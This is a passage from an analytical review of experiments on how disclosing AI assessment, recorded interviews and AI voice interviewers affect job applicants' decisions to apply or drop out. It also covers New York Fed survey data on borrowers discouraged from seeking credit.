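Women had some reason to be wary of human assessors. In a second experiment, Avery and colleagues (2024) asked people who work in tech to rate the applications out of 100. When the assessors could see names, women averaged 71.6 and men 74.5. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names. When assessors saw both the names and the AI's scores, it shrank to about one point, which could be due to chance. The AI's own scores for women and men were similar.

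That is evidence about the tool rather than the effect of disclosing it. The software scored applicants in both groups, including those who expected only a hiring team to assess them. A woman who left because she feared a biased human reader would also have been scored by AI if she had stayed. If the software marked women down but women believed it was fair, the same notice could attract them to a process biased against them.

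### A larger test in 2024

Some of the same researchers later tested a similar notice on more people in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). From April 2024, they advertised jobs for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. They asked 2,535 applicants to record answers to interview questions and told each one, at random, that either AI or the hiring team would assess the recordings.

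This time, mentioning AI lowered completion by only 3 percentage points, which could be chance, and women and men reacted similarly. It raised women's completion relative to men's by about 2 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 6 to a rise of 10. In the web developer experiment, the relative rise was about 30 points, with a plausible range from 12 to 49. The ranges do not overlap, so the two results differ by more than sampling chance would usually produce.

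One possible reason is that the applicants in 2024 were reacting more to the recorded interview than to the notice. Only 40% of them completed the interview, whoever was going to assess it, and people who dislike recording themselves may leave without thinking much about the assessor. The mix of applicants also differed, with women making up about a quarter of the people interested in the earlier web development job but 71% of those who applied to be content creators. By 2024, people had also had more time to hear good and bad things about AI in hiring. The researchers did not test which of these differences mattered.

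The later experiment is the better guide to the average effect of such a notice because it is larger and more recent. The effect could still be strong in a written interview for a job where women expect human bias, but employers can't count on a mention of AI to bring in more women.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Experiment | AI's role in the notice | What people had done so far | Effect of naming AI |
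|---|---|---|---|
| Bana and Boudreau | Matching people to a job | Received an invitation | Clicks fell by about a quarter |
| Keppeler | Helping a public employer recruit | Received an approach from the employer | Interest fell |
| Avery and colleagues (2024) | Assessing written answers | Sent a CV | Completion rose for women, fell for men |
| Avery and colleagues (2026) | Assessing recorded answers | Sent a CV | Little change |

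An invitation to apply is flattering if the job seeker thinks a person at the company read her profile and picked her out, and less flattering if she learns that software did it. But once she has applied and is waiting to be assessed, the alternative to AI is a stranger who may be prejudiced, tired or in a hurry. AI may seem better than that stranger, especially to someone who has had bad experiences with human recruiters.

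People's beliefs about human assessors also vary by occupation. In tech, women expect more bias than men do, so they have more to gain from an assessor they consider neutral. Avery and colleagues (2024) found that women in other kinds of work were also more likely to expect bias from humans than from AI, by 19 points. Men outside tech and STEM were less positive than men in those fields about applying where an employer uses AI, so the fall among men could be larger outside them. These are survey answers, and the 2024 recruitment shows that behaviour can differ greatly from what a simple explanation predicts.

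Averages also make the experiments harder to compare. The overall fall in clicks on the student platform could hide opposite changes among women and men, as total completion did for the web developers. None of the experiments varied the AI's role, the sector and the person making contact one at a time, so these explanations are plausible but not established.

The details of the notice may matter as much as the word "AI". *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* describes an experiment in which 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary screening systems. The systems' error rates varied independently of features such as explanations, appeals and the right to opt out. The choices suggested that people value these features for more than correcting errors. A field experiment could test this by adding a real right of appeal to some notices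 and counting who applies.

Reassurance without any such change may backfire. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a 2025 study by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler. Nearly 250 people took part in an online job application exercise and were told whether they had succeeded and who had decided. Whether the decision came from a manager, an algorithm or both had little effect on how fair they thought the process was. They thought it was fairer when told that the manager had a record of 1,000 unbiased decisions, but much less fair when told the same about the algorithm. The study measured opinions after a decision, not whether people would apply, but it gives employers reason not to put a vendor's claims of fairness in a job advertisement.

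### When employers say nothing

Piercy concluded that a company is probably better off saying less about its use of AI in hiring, "whether or not that is the just thing to do". He added that disclosure can expose companies to legal action. An employer that wants more applicants might conclude the same from the student experiment.

If the university platform deleted the line about AI from its emails, about 23 more students in every 1,000 would click, based on the draft's figures. The software would still pick the same students for the same jobs, and applicants would not be assessed more fairly. Measured deterrence would fall only because students no longer knew something that would have changed their minds, and some would spend an evening on an application they would rather not have made.

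Job seekers who are not told about AI can still suspect it and act on that suspicion. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,400 applicants who had completed a game-based skills test from the software company Equalture. Those who strongly suspected that an algorithm was involved reported changing their behaviour the most. Because everyone surveyed had applied, the results do not show that suspicion keeps people away.

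A repeat of the student experiment could therefore miss the students whom AI deters. In the 2023 draft, students who saw no source behaved like those who thought the employer had picked them, which suggests that they assumed a human was responsible. If students now assume that software picks everyone, those who see no source may also click at the lower rate found among students told that AI had picked them. The measured disclosure effect would then be zero, even though just as many students would be staying away because of AI, now in both groups.

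Telling job seekers about AI may have little effect because they do not mind it or because they already expect it. Comparing an AI notice with one that says a human will assess them, as Avery and colleagues (2026) did, helps to distinguish these explanations if applicants believe the human notice. Asking applicants what they think happens to their applications would help to show whether they believe it.

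## Recorded and AI-led job interviews

Many employers now ask applicants to record answers to interview questions without an interviewer present, or to answer questions from an AI interviewer. Applicants can be put off by the format, such as having to talk to a camera alone, or by the prospect of software judging them. An employer who confuses the two might pay for fairer software when applicants are leaving because of the format.

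### A click, a call or a recording

The last section drew on the AI notices in the 2024 recruitment by Avery and colleagues (2026), but that study mainly tested format. In the United States, 3,296 people applied for the three tech jobs by sending a CV and a short form. The researchers emailed them to say they had passed the first stage and randomly assigned each person one of three next steps.

| Next step | People | Share who completed it |
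|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% |

Both interviews used the same five questions. In the recorded one, applicants had a minute to practise each question and up to two minutes to answer, so it took about 15 minutes. They needed no appointment, yet far more of them dropped out than in the other interview. Forgetfulness is unlikely to be the reason, because a reminder after five to seven days made no significant difference.

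The recorded interview came in four versions, which make it possible to separate format from AI assessment. These are the completion rates:

| | Hiring team assesses | AI assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 44% | 42% |
| Video | 39% | 36% |

Adding a camera lowered completion by 6 points, more than chance would explain. Naming AI lowered it by 3 points, which could be chance. Even the most popular version, with no camera and no mention of AI, was 41 points below the control group, which only had to click. The least popular version was only another 8.5 points lower, so the interview format accounted for most of the drop in completion.

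AI may still deter more applicants indirectly, beyond those 3 points. A company that asks 2,500 people to record answers needs staff to watch every recording unless software scores them. If automated scoring leads employers to replace live interviews with recorded ones, AI is part of the reason applicants face the format that drives them away.

### How far to trust the comparison

The 45-point gap between clicking and recording overstates the effect of recording, because a click takes a second and any interview would lose some people. The live interview is a better comparison, with a gap of 28 points. Because the live group had only 94 people, the true gap could plausibly be from 18 to 38 points. Even 18 points is well above the plausible effect of AI assessment, which ranges from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 1.

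*The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment* (Avery, 2024), the registered plan, warned that the live group might be too small because the team could hold only a limited number of interviews. The plan also distinguished people who never click the link in the email from people who click but do not finish. Click rates would allow a fair comparison between the groups, because everyone's first task was to click. The main published results instead use completion, which combines applicants who left after reading the email with those who left after seeing the first question.

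Everyone in the experiment had already applied when they learned about the next step. The results therefore measure drop-out and cannot show how many people would have decided not to apply if the job advertisement had mentioned a recorded interview.

Employers might defend a demanding step by arguing that it removes people who are unqualified or not serious. The researchers checked this by looking at the strongest applicants separately.

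| Applicants | Confirmed interest (control) | Completed recording | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 40% | 47% |
| College degree or higher | 87% | 41% | 47% |
| Top tenth by CV score | 92% | 44% | 48% |
| Top tenth by experience | 89% | 36% | 41% |

Recorded interviews deter the most qualified applicants, as Avery and colleagues conclude, but for the most part they deter everyone else to the same degree. Only the most experienced group, with at least 14 years of relevant work, seems to have left at a higher rate. So the employer lost about half of its applicants, and the remaining pool was no better qualified.

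### Why people did not finish

To find out why people left, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 606 people from the survey site Prolific. All had skills that matched one of the jobs and said they would apply for it if they were looking for work. Half read an invitation to a recorded video interview, and the other half an invitation to a live one. They then answered questions about what they expected.

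| Belief | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants invited | 21% | 35% |
| Number who would finish the interview | 99 | 165 |
| Fairness of the method, out of 10 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Time and effort needed, out of 10 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Hourly wage | $36.72 | $36.86 |

Participants thought the recorded interview was less fair and that they would have more rivals. They did not think it was more work or that it signalled a worse job. If there is one job and everyone who finishes is equally likely to get it, their estimates of the number of rivals imply a chance of about 1% after a live interview and 0.6% after a recorded one. Students in *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* may have reasoned similarly when they learned that an algorithm had invited them.

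The belief about rivals was correct, because recorded interviews let an employer invite many more people. In the tech recruitment, about 75% of applicants were invited to a recorded interview and 3% to a live one. Participants told that 75% had been invited rated their likelihood of finishing at 6.5 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for those told 3%. The drop was similar for live and recorded interviews, which suggests that people value an invitation less when most applicants get one.

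The evidence on fairness is weaker. People who thought the method fair were more likely to say they would finish, but the study did not vary fairness at random, so a general dislike of recorded interviews could explain both answers. All of these findings also rest on what people said they would do, though their answers were fairly close to what applicants did in the real recruitment. If only those who rated their likelihood of finishing at 9 or 10 had finished, completion would have been 69% for the live interview and 47% for the recorded one, compared with the actual 68% and 40%.

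### Women left more often, and the AI scored them higher

Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The evidence that the format caused this gap is weaker. In the control group, women were slightly more likely than men to confirm their interest, so the difference between the two groups was about 7 points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 18. There was no similar pattern by race.

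Professional recruiters and the platform's AI then scored the same 1,019 completed interviews. The platform was HireVue, according to Avery's registered plan. Its AI reads only a transcript of what the applicant says. The AI scored women higher than the recruiters did, and men lower. Women made up 41% of the people who finished the interview, 52% of the AI's top quarter and 37% of the recruiters' top quarter.

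Those shares are enough to calculate what an audit would find. The last column also uses completion rates of roughly 38% for women and 43% for men, estimated from the published tables.

| Who picks the top quarter | Women's selection rate divided by men's, among people who finished | The same, among everyone asked to record |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.54 | 1.36 |
| Human recruiters | 0.84 | 0.74 |

An auditor who looked at completed interviews would find no sign that the AI disadvantages women and would conclude that it treats them better than human recruiters do. If anything, the auditor would worry about men, whose impact ratio would be 0.65, or 0.82 under New York's median-based formula if the scores follow a bell curve. Neither figure would show that the interview itself had driven away more women than men.

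When human recruiters score the interviews, women's pass rate is 0.84 times men's among people who finished, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but 0.74 times men's among everyone asked to record, which is below it. When the AI scores them, women pass at a higher rate than men on both measures. In the totals, its higher scores for women more than make up for the women who dropped out, though only those who finished benefit. If women had finished at the same rate as men and scored as well as the women who did finish, about 13% more of them would have met the AI's cutoff.

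The AI may also have assessed applicants more accurately than the recruiters did. Its scores were better than the recruiters' at predicting who would find a new job or role within a year. Some of those later employers may have used the same platform, which would make its scores look more predictive than they are. The more accurate the tool is, the more an employer loses when applicants drop out, because it misses a good assessment of each of them.

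### An AI that phones the applicant

A much larger experiment in the Philippines found little sign that applicants avoided AI interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff for large US and European companies. The firm received about 70,000 applications, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. Human recruiters interviewed the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed the second, and the third could choose between them. The AI held a conversation with applicants, asked follow-up questions and said at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and the AI told applicants so.

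In the AI group, 9.7% of applicants received a job offer, compared with 8.7% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. The latest version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the people hired were no less productive.

These rates are shares of everyone assigned to an interview, including people who never finished it. About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. People who hung up count as not receiving an offer, so the 12% rise in offers already accounts for them. Counting only completed interviews would have left them out. They still lost their chance at the job, even though offers rose on average.

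Given a choice of interviewer, 78% of applicants picked the AI. The procedure may have nudged them toward it, because the AI phoned anyone who had not yet decided, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Someone already talking to the AI might continue with it. Convenience may matter too, since applicants could book AI interviews faster, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

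Some applicants may also have expected better treatment. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so the figures are rough, but they fit the finding that women in US tech expected less bias from AI than from a hiring team.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. All the applicants had applied before learning who would interview them, as in the US experiment.

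### What the choice tells the employer

Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer could reduce deterrence, since anyone who dislikes AI can ask for a person. But employers can also learn something about applicants from their choice. In the Philippines, applicants who picked the AI had lower language and analytical scores than those who picked a human.

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are strong and 50 are weak, and that 35 of the strong ones and 43 of the weak ones choose the AI interviewer. Of the 78 people who choose the AI, 45% are strong. Of the 22 who choose a human, 15 are strong, or 68%. An employer who knows this pattern has a reason, even before the interviews, to prefer applicants who choose a human.

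Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the Philippine data to model what happens next. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* (2026) summarises three cases:

- If employers ignore the choice, applicants gain and employers lose. Applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better, and employers hire more people, including more poor matches.
- If employers use the choice and applicants don't realise it, hiring becomes more accurate. Strong applicants gain and weak ones lose.
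- If both sides understand the signal, employers and strong applicants gain slightly. Weak applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

In the model, which was fitted to one experiment, overall welfare is highest when human and AI screening are combined. Its results depend on which applicants choose which interviewer. In another occupation, strong applicants might prefer the AI, and asking for a human would then count against people.

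The signal could disadvantage people who have a good reason to opt out. An applicant with a stammer may ask for a human because she fears that speech software will misunderstand her, and the employer may wrongly judge her ability from that request. In the Philippine experiment, recruiters who handled remote applications could not see whether an applicant had chosen the interviewer or been assigned one, so the choice could not influence their decisions.

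### Whether the people who left lost anything

Some people who abandon an interview never much wanted the job. The best evidence for this is *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *Better Together*. Two of its four authors work for micro1, the recruitment platform that supplied the AI interviewer.

The platform advertised a job for a junior software engineer and received applications from 34,493 people. It invited 25,536 of them, chosen at random, to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task. Three-quarters of those invited did not complete the interview. The dropout rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. Experience, education, gender and CV quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

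Five months later, the researchers looked up 3,641 applicants on LinkedIn, including everyone on the shortlist and the people with the best CV scores.

| Applicants invited to the AI interview | Share reporting a new job |
|---|---|
| Did not complete it | 16.0% |
| Completed it but failed | 21.1% |
| All who completed it | 22.4% |

People who failed the interview got nothing from it, yet they found jobs more often than people who dropped out. Aka and colleagues suggest that finishing a long interview is a sign of how hard someone is looking for work. If so, some drop-outs were browsing or half-interested and lost little by leaving.

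Drop-outs reported fewer new jobs, which suggests that people did not commonly leave because they had better offers. But lower placement doesn't prove that leaving was harmless. A parent with little free time might abandon long interviews everywhere and so find work more slowly, as might someone who is put off by AI interviews and keeps meeting them. People who search less actively may also be slower to update LinkedIn, which would exaggerate the gap. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish motivation from a willingness to put up with the burdens of applying from their data.

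About 6,400 people spent some 4,170 hours on the AI interview, while the recruiters' workload fell by an estimated 78 hours. Applicants spent roughly 53 hours for each hour the employer saved. Among finalists, 54% of the AI group passed the last interview, compared with 34% of the other group, but each group had only 35 finalists, so the difference could be due to chance.

The US tech recruitment gives a rough idea of how much drop-out is harmless. For every 100 people asked to record an interview, 60 did not finish. People in the control group only had to click a link to say they still wanted the job, and 15 of every 100 did not, presumably because they had lost interest, found another job or missed the email. So about a quarter of the 60 would have dropped out anyway. The other 45 would have clicked the link, though clicking takes almost no effort and some of them may not have wanted the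 job much.

### Why one AI interview lost so many more people than another

Most applicants in the Philippines preferred an AI interviewer to a human, while most applicants for the software job did not go through with an AI interview. These results are compatible, because someone choosing between two interviewers has, for the moment, accepted that there will be an interview, while someone who is emailed a link can also ignore it. A person could easily prefer AI to a human and still think that neither interview is worth the trouble.

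Whether an interview is worth doing depends on the chance of success and the time it takes, and both differed between the two jobs. The Philippine firm had a steady supply of vacancies and offered a job to anyone above its standard, so applicants were hardly competing with each other. About one in ten got an offer after a phone interview of 10 to 20 minutes and a half-hour test. The software job had 35 places in the final round for the 25,536 people in the AI group, or about one for every 730. Each of them had to spend 30 to 40 minutes before a recruiter looked at their application. Applicants may not have known the exact odds, but everyone was invited to the interview, so an invitation didn't show that an applicant was ahead of the others.

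The experiments also used AI in different roles. The US tech recruitment experiment varied who assessed a recording, and completion rates barely changed. The Philippine experiment kept the conversation but varied who asked the questions, and about one applicant in 20 refused. The large loss in the US occurred when there was no conversation. This suggests that applicants mind talking to nobody more than they mind AI, although no single experiment has compared a recording, an AI conversation and a human conversation for the same job.

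An employer that wants fewer drop-outs could therefore invite fewer people, tell them how many it has invited, or replace the recording with a conversation. It could also describe the interview in the job advertisement. This would spare people a wasted application, but those it deterred would no longer be counted as drop-outs. Suppose 100 people apply, 60 drop out at the recorded interview and 40 finish it. If the advertisement had mentioned the interview, 30 of the 60 might never have applied. The employer would then have 70 applicants and the same 40 completed interviews, so its completion rate would rise from 40% to 57%.

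## An experiment that scored the people who did not apply

An employer cannot tell whether the people who stayed away would have been good hires, because it has no applications from them. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, addressed this problem with an online experiment in which all participants wrote an application before deciding whether to submit it. Evaluators scored every application, including those that participants chose not to submit.

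### A sure £4 or a chance of £16

The 1,191 participants were UK residents recruited on Prolific, and about half were women. They began with one-minute rounds of adding two-digit numbers. Each then wrote a short application for an imaginary job doing the same sums, describing their motivation and strategy and guessing how many sums they had got right. They then chose whether to apply under each of four arrangements, or regimes:

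- **Human:** another Prolific user, in the role of employer, scores the applications from 1 to 10.
- **Human with GPT advice:** the employer sees ChatGPT's scores before giving the final ones.
- **GPT with human advice:** ChatGPT sees the employer's scores before giving the final ones.
- **GPT alone:** ChatGPT scores the applications without help.

In each regime, the scores ranked the participant against three others. Applicants got £16 if they came first and nothing otherwise, while people who did not apply got £4 for certain. Applying is worth, on average, £16 times the chance of coming first, so a person indifferent to risk should apply if that chance is above 25%.

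In every regime, success is worth £16 and applying means giving up £4. A participant who applies to the human but not to ChatGPT therefore probably expects ChatGPT to rank them lower or dislikes being judged by it. Because one of the four must win, the average chance of coming first is always 25%, so ChatGPT can worsen some people's chances only by improving other people's.

### Who stopped applying

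| Share who applied | Human | Human with GPT advice | GPT with human advice | GPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 33.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| Men | 33.1% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 30.0% |

Replacing the human with ChatGPT lowered applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 points among men. Chance alone would produce changes this large about one time in 100 for women and one time in 20 for men. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe the effect as stronger for women but do not report a test of the 1.4-point difference, which chance could easily produce.

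When a human made the final decision with ChatGPT's advice, men's applications returned almost to the human-only level, but women's recovered only about half of their drop. When ChatGPT decided with human advice, men's applications recovered about a third of the drop and women's about a fifth. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, so these mixed arrangements may become common. An employer could meet that requirement and still lose some applicants.

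The falls in the table are net figures, because some people preferred ChatGPT. In all, 396 people applied to the human and 350 to ChatGPT working alone, a net loss of 46. If the researchers used the usual test for paired yes-or-no choices, their results imply that roughly 115 people applied only to the human and roughly 70 only to ChatGPT. Some of these people were probably close to indifferent, but ChatGPT may still have deterred more than twice as many people as the net loss of 46.

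An audit would have found almost none of this. Women made up 49.7% of applicants under the human and 48.6% under ChatGPT alone. Even an auditor who knew the whole eligible pool would find that women applied to ChatGPT at 0.96 times the men's rate, well above the four-fifths threshold. Impact ratios compare groups with each other, so they do not reveal deterrence that affects both groups about equally.

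### Willingness to compete

Before the application stage, the researchers measured how willing people were to compete, using a test that the economists Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund published in 2007. Participants did the sums once for 40p per correct answer and once in a tournament, where the best of four earned £1.60 per correct answer and the others earned nothing. They then chose one of these payment schemes for another round. The researchers classed those who chose the tournament, 37% of men and 31% of women, as competitive.

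| Share who applied | Human | Human with GPT advice | GPT with human advice | GPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less competitive women (406 people) | 23.4% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Less competitive men (379) | 20.3% | 20.1% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Competitive women (184) | 55.4% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Competitive men (222) | 55.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% | 54.1% |

The last row is derived from the paper's other figures. Less competitive people account for about 34 of the 46 lost applications, partly because they make up two-thirds of the sample. They also applied less often to begin with, so the loss was a fifth of the applications they sent to the human, compared with about a twentieth for competitive people. Having a human make the final decision brought back applications from less competitive men and competitive women, but hardly any from less competitive women.

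This pattern depends on how the researchers measured competitiveness. As a check, they also measured it by whether participants chose, after the first round of sums, to be paid for that round by tournament rules. They describe the results as qualitatively identical, but among women the pattern reverses. On this second measure, ChatGPT alone lowered applications by 9.7 points among competitive women and by 2.5 points among less competitive women, and the smaller fall could be due to chance. The researchers also had not registered any hypothesis about competitiveness in advance. The evidence that applications fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that less competitive people accounted for the fall.

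### How the missing applicants scored

| | Score expected from GPT | Score from GPT | Score from human | Applicants' chance of coming first minus non-applicants', GPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less competitive women | 5.86 | 6.24 | 6.70 | +5.2 points |
| Competitive women | 6.51 | 6.16 | 6.66 | +3.5 points |
| Less competitive men | 5.94 | 4.86 | 6.78 | +5.5 points |
| Competitive men | 6.76 | 4.71 | 6.58 | +0.7 points |

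Less competitive women got the highest average score from ChatGPT, although competitive women scored about the same. The less competitive women were also the only group that expected a lower score than it got. Irlenbusch and colleagues write in their abstract that these women applied least often, but their figures show that less competitive men applied even less often when ChatGPT was the only evaluator.

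ChatGPT scored women about 1.4 points higher than men on average. The researchers report that chance would produce the gaps between less competitive women and the two groups of men about one time in 11, which is hard to reconcile with the averages and spreads they publish. With groups this large, a standard t-test on those figures would give a probability far below one in 1,000, so one of the published numbers may be wrong.

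A high score from ChatGPT does not show that someone would be good at the job. The scores were only loosely related to how many sums people had solved. The researchers report a correlation above 0.144 in every regime, and at 0.144 the scores would explain about 2% of the variation. Human employers scored all four groups almost equally, so women's lead in ChatGPT's scores comes from how it read the applications. VoxDev's article *AI in hiring* warns that AI tools can reduce some human biases while introducing new patterns of discrimination.

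The £16 depended on rank, so the researchers also calculated each participant's chance of coming first across all possible groups of four. The last column of the table compares these chances for applicants and non-applicants, after adjusting for risk tolerance and skill at the sums. Under ChatGPT alone, applicants had slightly better chances in all four of the table's groups, but each difference could be random variation. The people who did not apply were not clearly weaker candidates than those who did.

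When a human did the screening, the results were similar, except that competitive women who applied had chances 9.3 points better than those who did not. Irlenbusch and colleagues also argue that overconfidence led competitive men with poor chances to apply under human screening. These men did expect higher scores than they got, but those who applied had chances only one point lower than those who did not, a difference that could easily be random.

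Most of the non-applicants in these comparisons had not been deterred by AI. Of the 841 people who did not apply to ChatGPT alone, only about 115 had applied to the human. The rest turned down both, perhaps because they preferred a guaranteed £4. Comparing the scores of those 115 with the scores of people who applied to ChatGPT would test whether AI drives away good candidates. The experiment collected the necessary data, but the paper does not report this comparison.

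Even people with good chances could reasonably decide not to apply. Someone with a 30% chance of coming first would earn £4.80 on average by applying, but might prefer £4 for certain. People who described themselves as willing to take risks applied much more often.

All four groups expected ChatGPT to score them 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than a human would. If everyone's score falls by the same amount, nobody's rank changes, so expecting a lower score is a reason not to apply only for people who think their score will fall more than other people's. The researchers asked about expected scores after the application decisions. When they adjusted for the answers, the drop in applications stayed the same size, and they concluded that beliefs do not explain why competitive people kept applying. But the adjustment used the same answers for all four of a person's decisions, so it could hardly have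 changed the differences between regimes. A better test would be whether the people who withdrew were those who expected the largest fall in score.

### How far the result applies to real jobs

The stakes were small. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen part of the experiment, and each application decision had a one-in-16 chance of being chosen. A person with a 30% chance of coming first therefore lost an average of 5p by not applying. Someone who needs a job to pay the rent may apply even if they dislike the evaluator. On the other hand, participants had already written their applications, so they didn't face the effort that puts many people off applying for real jobs.

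Each person also saw all four regimes side by side, which draws more attention to the evaluator than a single job advertisement does. The researchers randomised the order of the decisions, but participants read about all four regimes before making their first decision. Showing each person only one regime would avoid this problem, but detecting a fall of about 4 points would then take more than 2,000 people per regime.

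The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants read only that "ChatGPT" would score them, so the choice of model affected their scores but not their decisions to apply. A newer model might not favour women's applications, in which case less competitive women would no longer stand out as strong candidates the employer had lost.

Several of the results are also close to the conventional limit for statistical significance, a 5% probability of arising by chance. That probability is 4.8% for the fall among men, 5.7% for the fall among less competitive women, and 4.1% for those women's underestimate of their scores. The researchers made dozens of comparisons, so a few results like these would be likely even if AI made no difference. The evidence for the overall fall among women is stronger, because its probability of arising by chance is 1% and the researchers had registered the hypothesis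 in advance.

### Evaluators that ignore gender

Half of the participants read that evaluators would see their gender. The other half read the same instructions without any mention of gender and applied at similar rates. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of several percentage points. Leaving gender out of the instructions is also a weaker treatment than promising to ignore it, particularly because every participant had already answered a question about gender and read that another participant might see the answers.

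In other experiments, people knew how the algorithm treated gender. *Inclusive AI in hiring* (Ip, 2025) used mock labour markets in which people decided whether to apply for a competitive job. According to Irlenbusch and colleagues, knowing that an algorithm might be gender-biased deterred qualified women, and a gender-blind algorithm brought them back. But algorithms that gave men and women an equal chance of success attracted the most women, while participants considered gender-blind ones the fairest.

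An algorithm that ignores gender may still favour men if it rewards something more common among them, such as a career without breaks. An algorithm designed to equalise men's and women's chances would correct for that, but it or its designer usually has to take gender into account. An employer may therefore have to choose between the method that attracts more women and the one that applicants think is fairer.

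In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Debiasing on Applicant Quality and Gender Diversity*, Awad, Balafoutas and colleagues (2023) gave a representative sample of 1,002 people in the US the chance to apply to a human evaluator, an AI evaluator or a debiased version of either. Using AI changed neither the quality of applicants nor the mix of women and men. Debiasing either kind of evaluator raised the share of women without reducing the number of strong applicants. The result for AI is compatible with the fall that Irlenbusch and colleagues found, because women's share of applicants barely changed in their study either.

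People's preferences between evaluators are a poor guide to how many will not apply. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, asked 744 US workers whether a human manager or an algorithm should decide between them and another worker, with 50p for the one hired. Only 47% chose the algorithm, although it picked the better worker 67% of the time and managers did so 56% of the time. When workers knew that the algorithm ignored gender, 59% chose it. Showing workers the formula of the algorithm that did use gender, which took 0.35 points off a man's predicted score, did not make it more popular. The journal version (2026) reports the same pattern. Nobody in this experiment could decline to apply, so the 53% who chose a manager might all have accepted the algorithm if it had been the only option.

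In the hypothetical choices in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, giving a human the final decision made job seekers about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, roughly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. An independent bias audit added only 7 points. But in the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, where people could take £4 instead of applying, replacing ChatGPT alone with a human advised by ChatGPT raised applications by about 2 points.

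## Borrowers who expect to be refused

Researchers can find discouraged borrowers by asking households why they did not apply for credit. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has done this regularly since 2013. The evidence mostly concerns credit scores, which are statistical ratings much older than modern AI.

### Asking people why they did not apply

The questions belong to the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which covers about 1,300 US household heads. The New York Fed's *2015 SCE Credit Access survey questionaire* gives the wording. People first say whether they applied for any of seven kinds of credit in the past 12 months, including credit cards, mortgages and car loans. Those who applied for none then choose one or more of five reasons: they had no need, applying took too long, interest rates were too high, they did not know how to apply, or "I did not think I would get approved".

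According to the New York Fed's *Interactive Chart Guide for SCE Credit Access Survey*, the bank counts as discouraged everyone who picks the last reason. This leaves out people put off only by the length of the process, who pick a different answer.

The survey shows how much a rejection rate can miss. *Introducing the SCE Credit Access Survey* (Liberty Street Economics, 2014) reports that in most of the first year's surveys, about 33% of household heads had got all the credit they applied for, 11% had been refused at least some of it, and 7% were discouraged from applying. Lenders had therefore refused 11 of every 44 applicants, a rejection rate of 25%. Counting the discouraged, 18 of every 51 people who wanted credit, or 35%, went without at least some of it.

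The discouraged share has fluctuated since then. It fell from 7.9% in October 2015 to 6.3% in June 2016, according to the New York Fed's *Consumers’ Credit Market Experiences Improve; Expectations for Future Credit Approval Dip*. The New York Fed's *Consumers Report Higher Credit Rejection Rates, Expect Fewer Credit Applications* (2024) gives averages of 5.2% for 2023 and 6.0% for 2024. Tanzi's *Americans see growing risk they’ll get turned down for loans* (2025) reports that the share reached 8.5% in February 2025, the highest since the survey began. EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* puts it at 7.2% that June and 8% in October.

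Small changes in this series mean little. With 1,300 respondents, a reading of 8% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the fall between February and June 2025 could be chance. The bank also runs the survey every four months and asks about the past 12 months each time, so one discouraging month can affect three surveys in a row. The rise from an average of 6.0% in 2024 to 7.9% in 2025 is harder to attribute to chance.

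The rejection rate fell from 24.8% in October 2025 to 15.9% in February 2026, the lowest since June 2021 (Derby 2026, in *NY Fed*). Yet *Credit Access Concerns Persist* (2026), from the lenders' trade association AFSA, reports that people's estimates of their chance of refusal rose for cards, car loans and mortgages. The share of people who applied rose from 41% to 44%, which suggests that the drop in rejections was not caused by pessimistic people ceasing to apply, which can also lower the rate.

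The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* summary for June 2026 reports that the rejection rate was 16.1% and that expected rejection fell for every type of credit. It does not give the share of borrowers who were discouraged from applying. EMARKETER's *Consumers don’t think they can get credit or pay minimum debts* reports that 45.9% of people in August said credit had become harder to get, up from 40.9% a year earlier.

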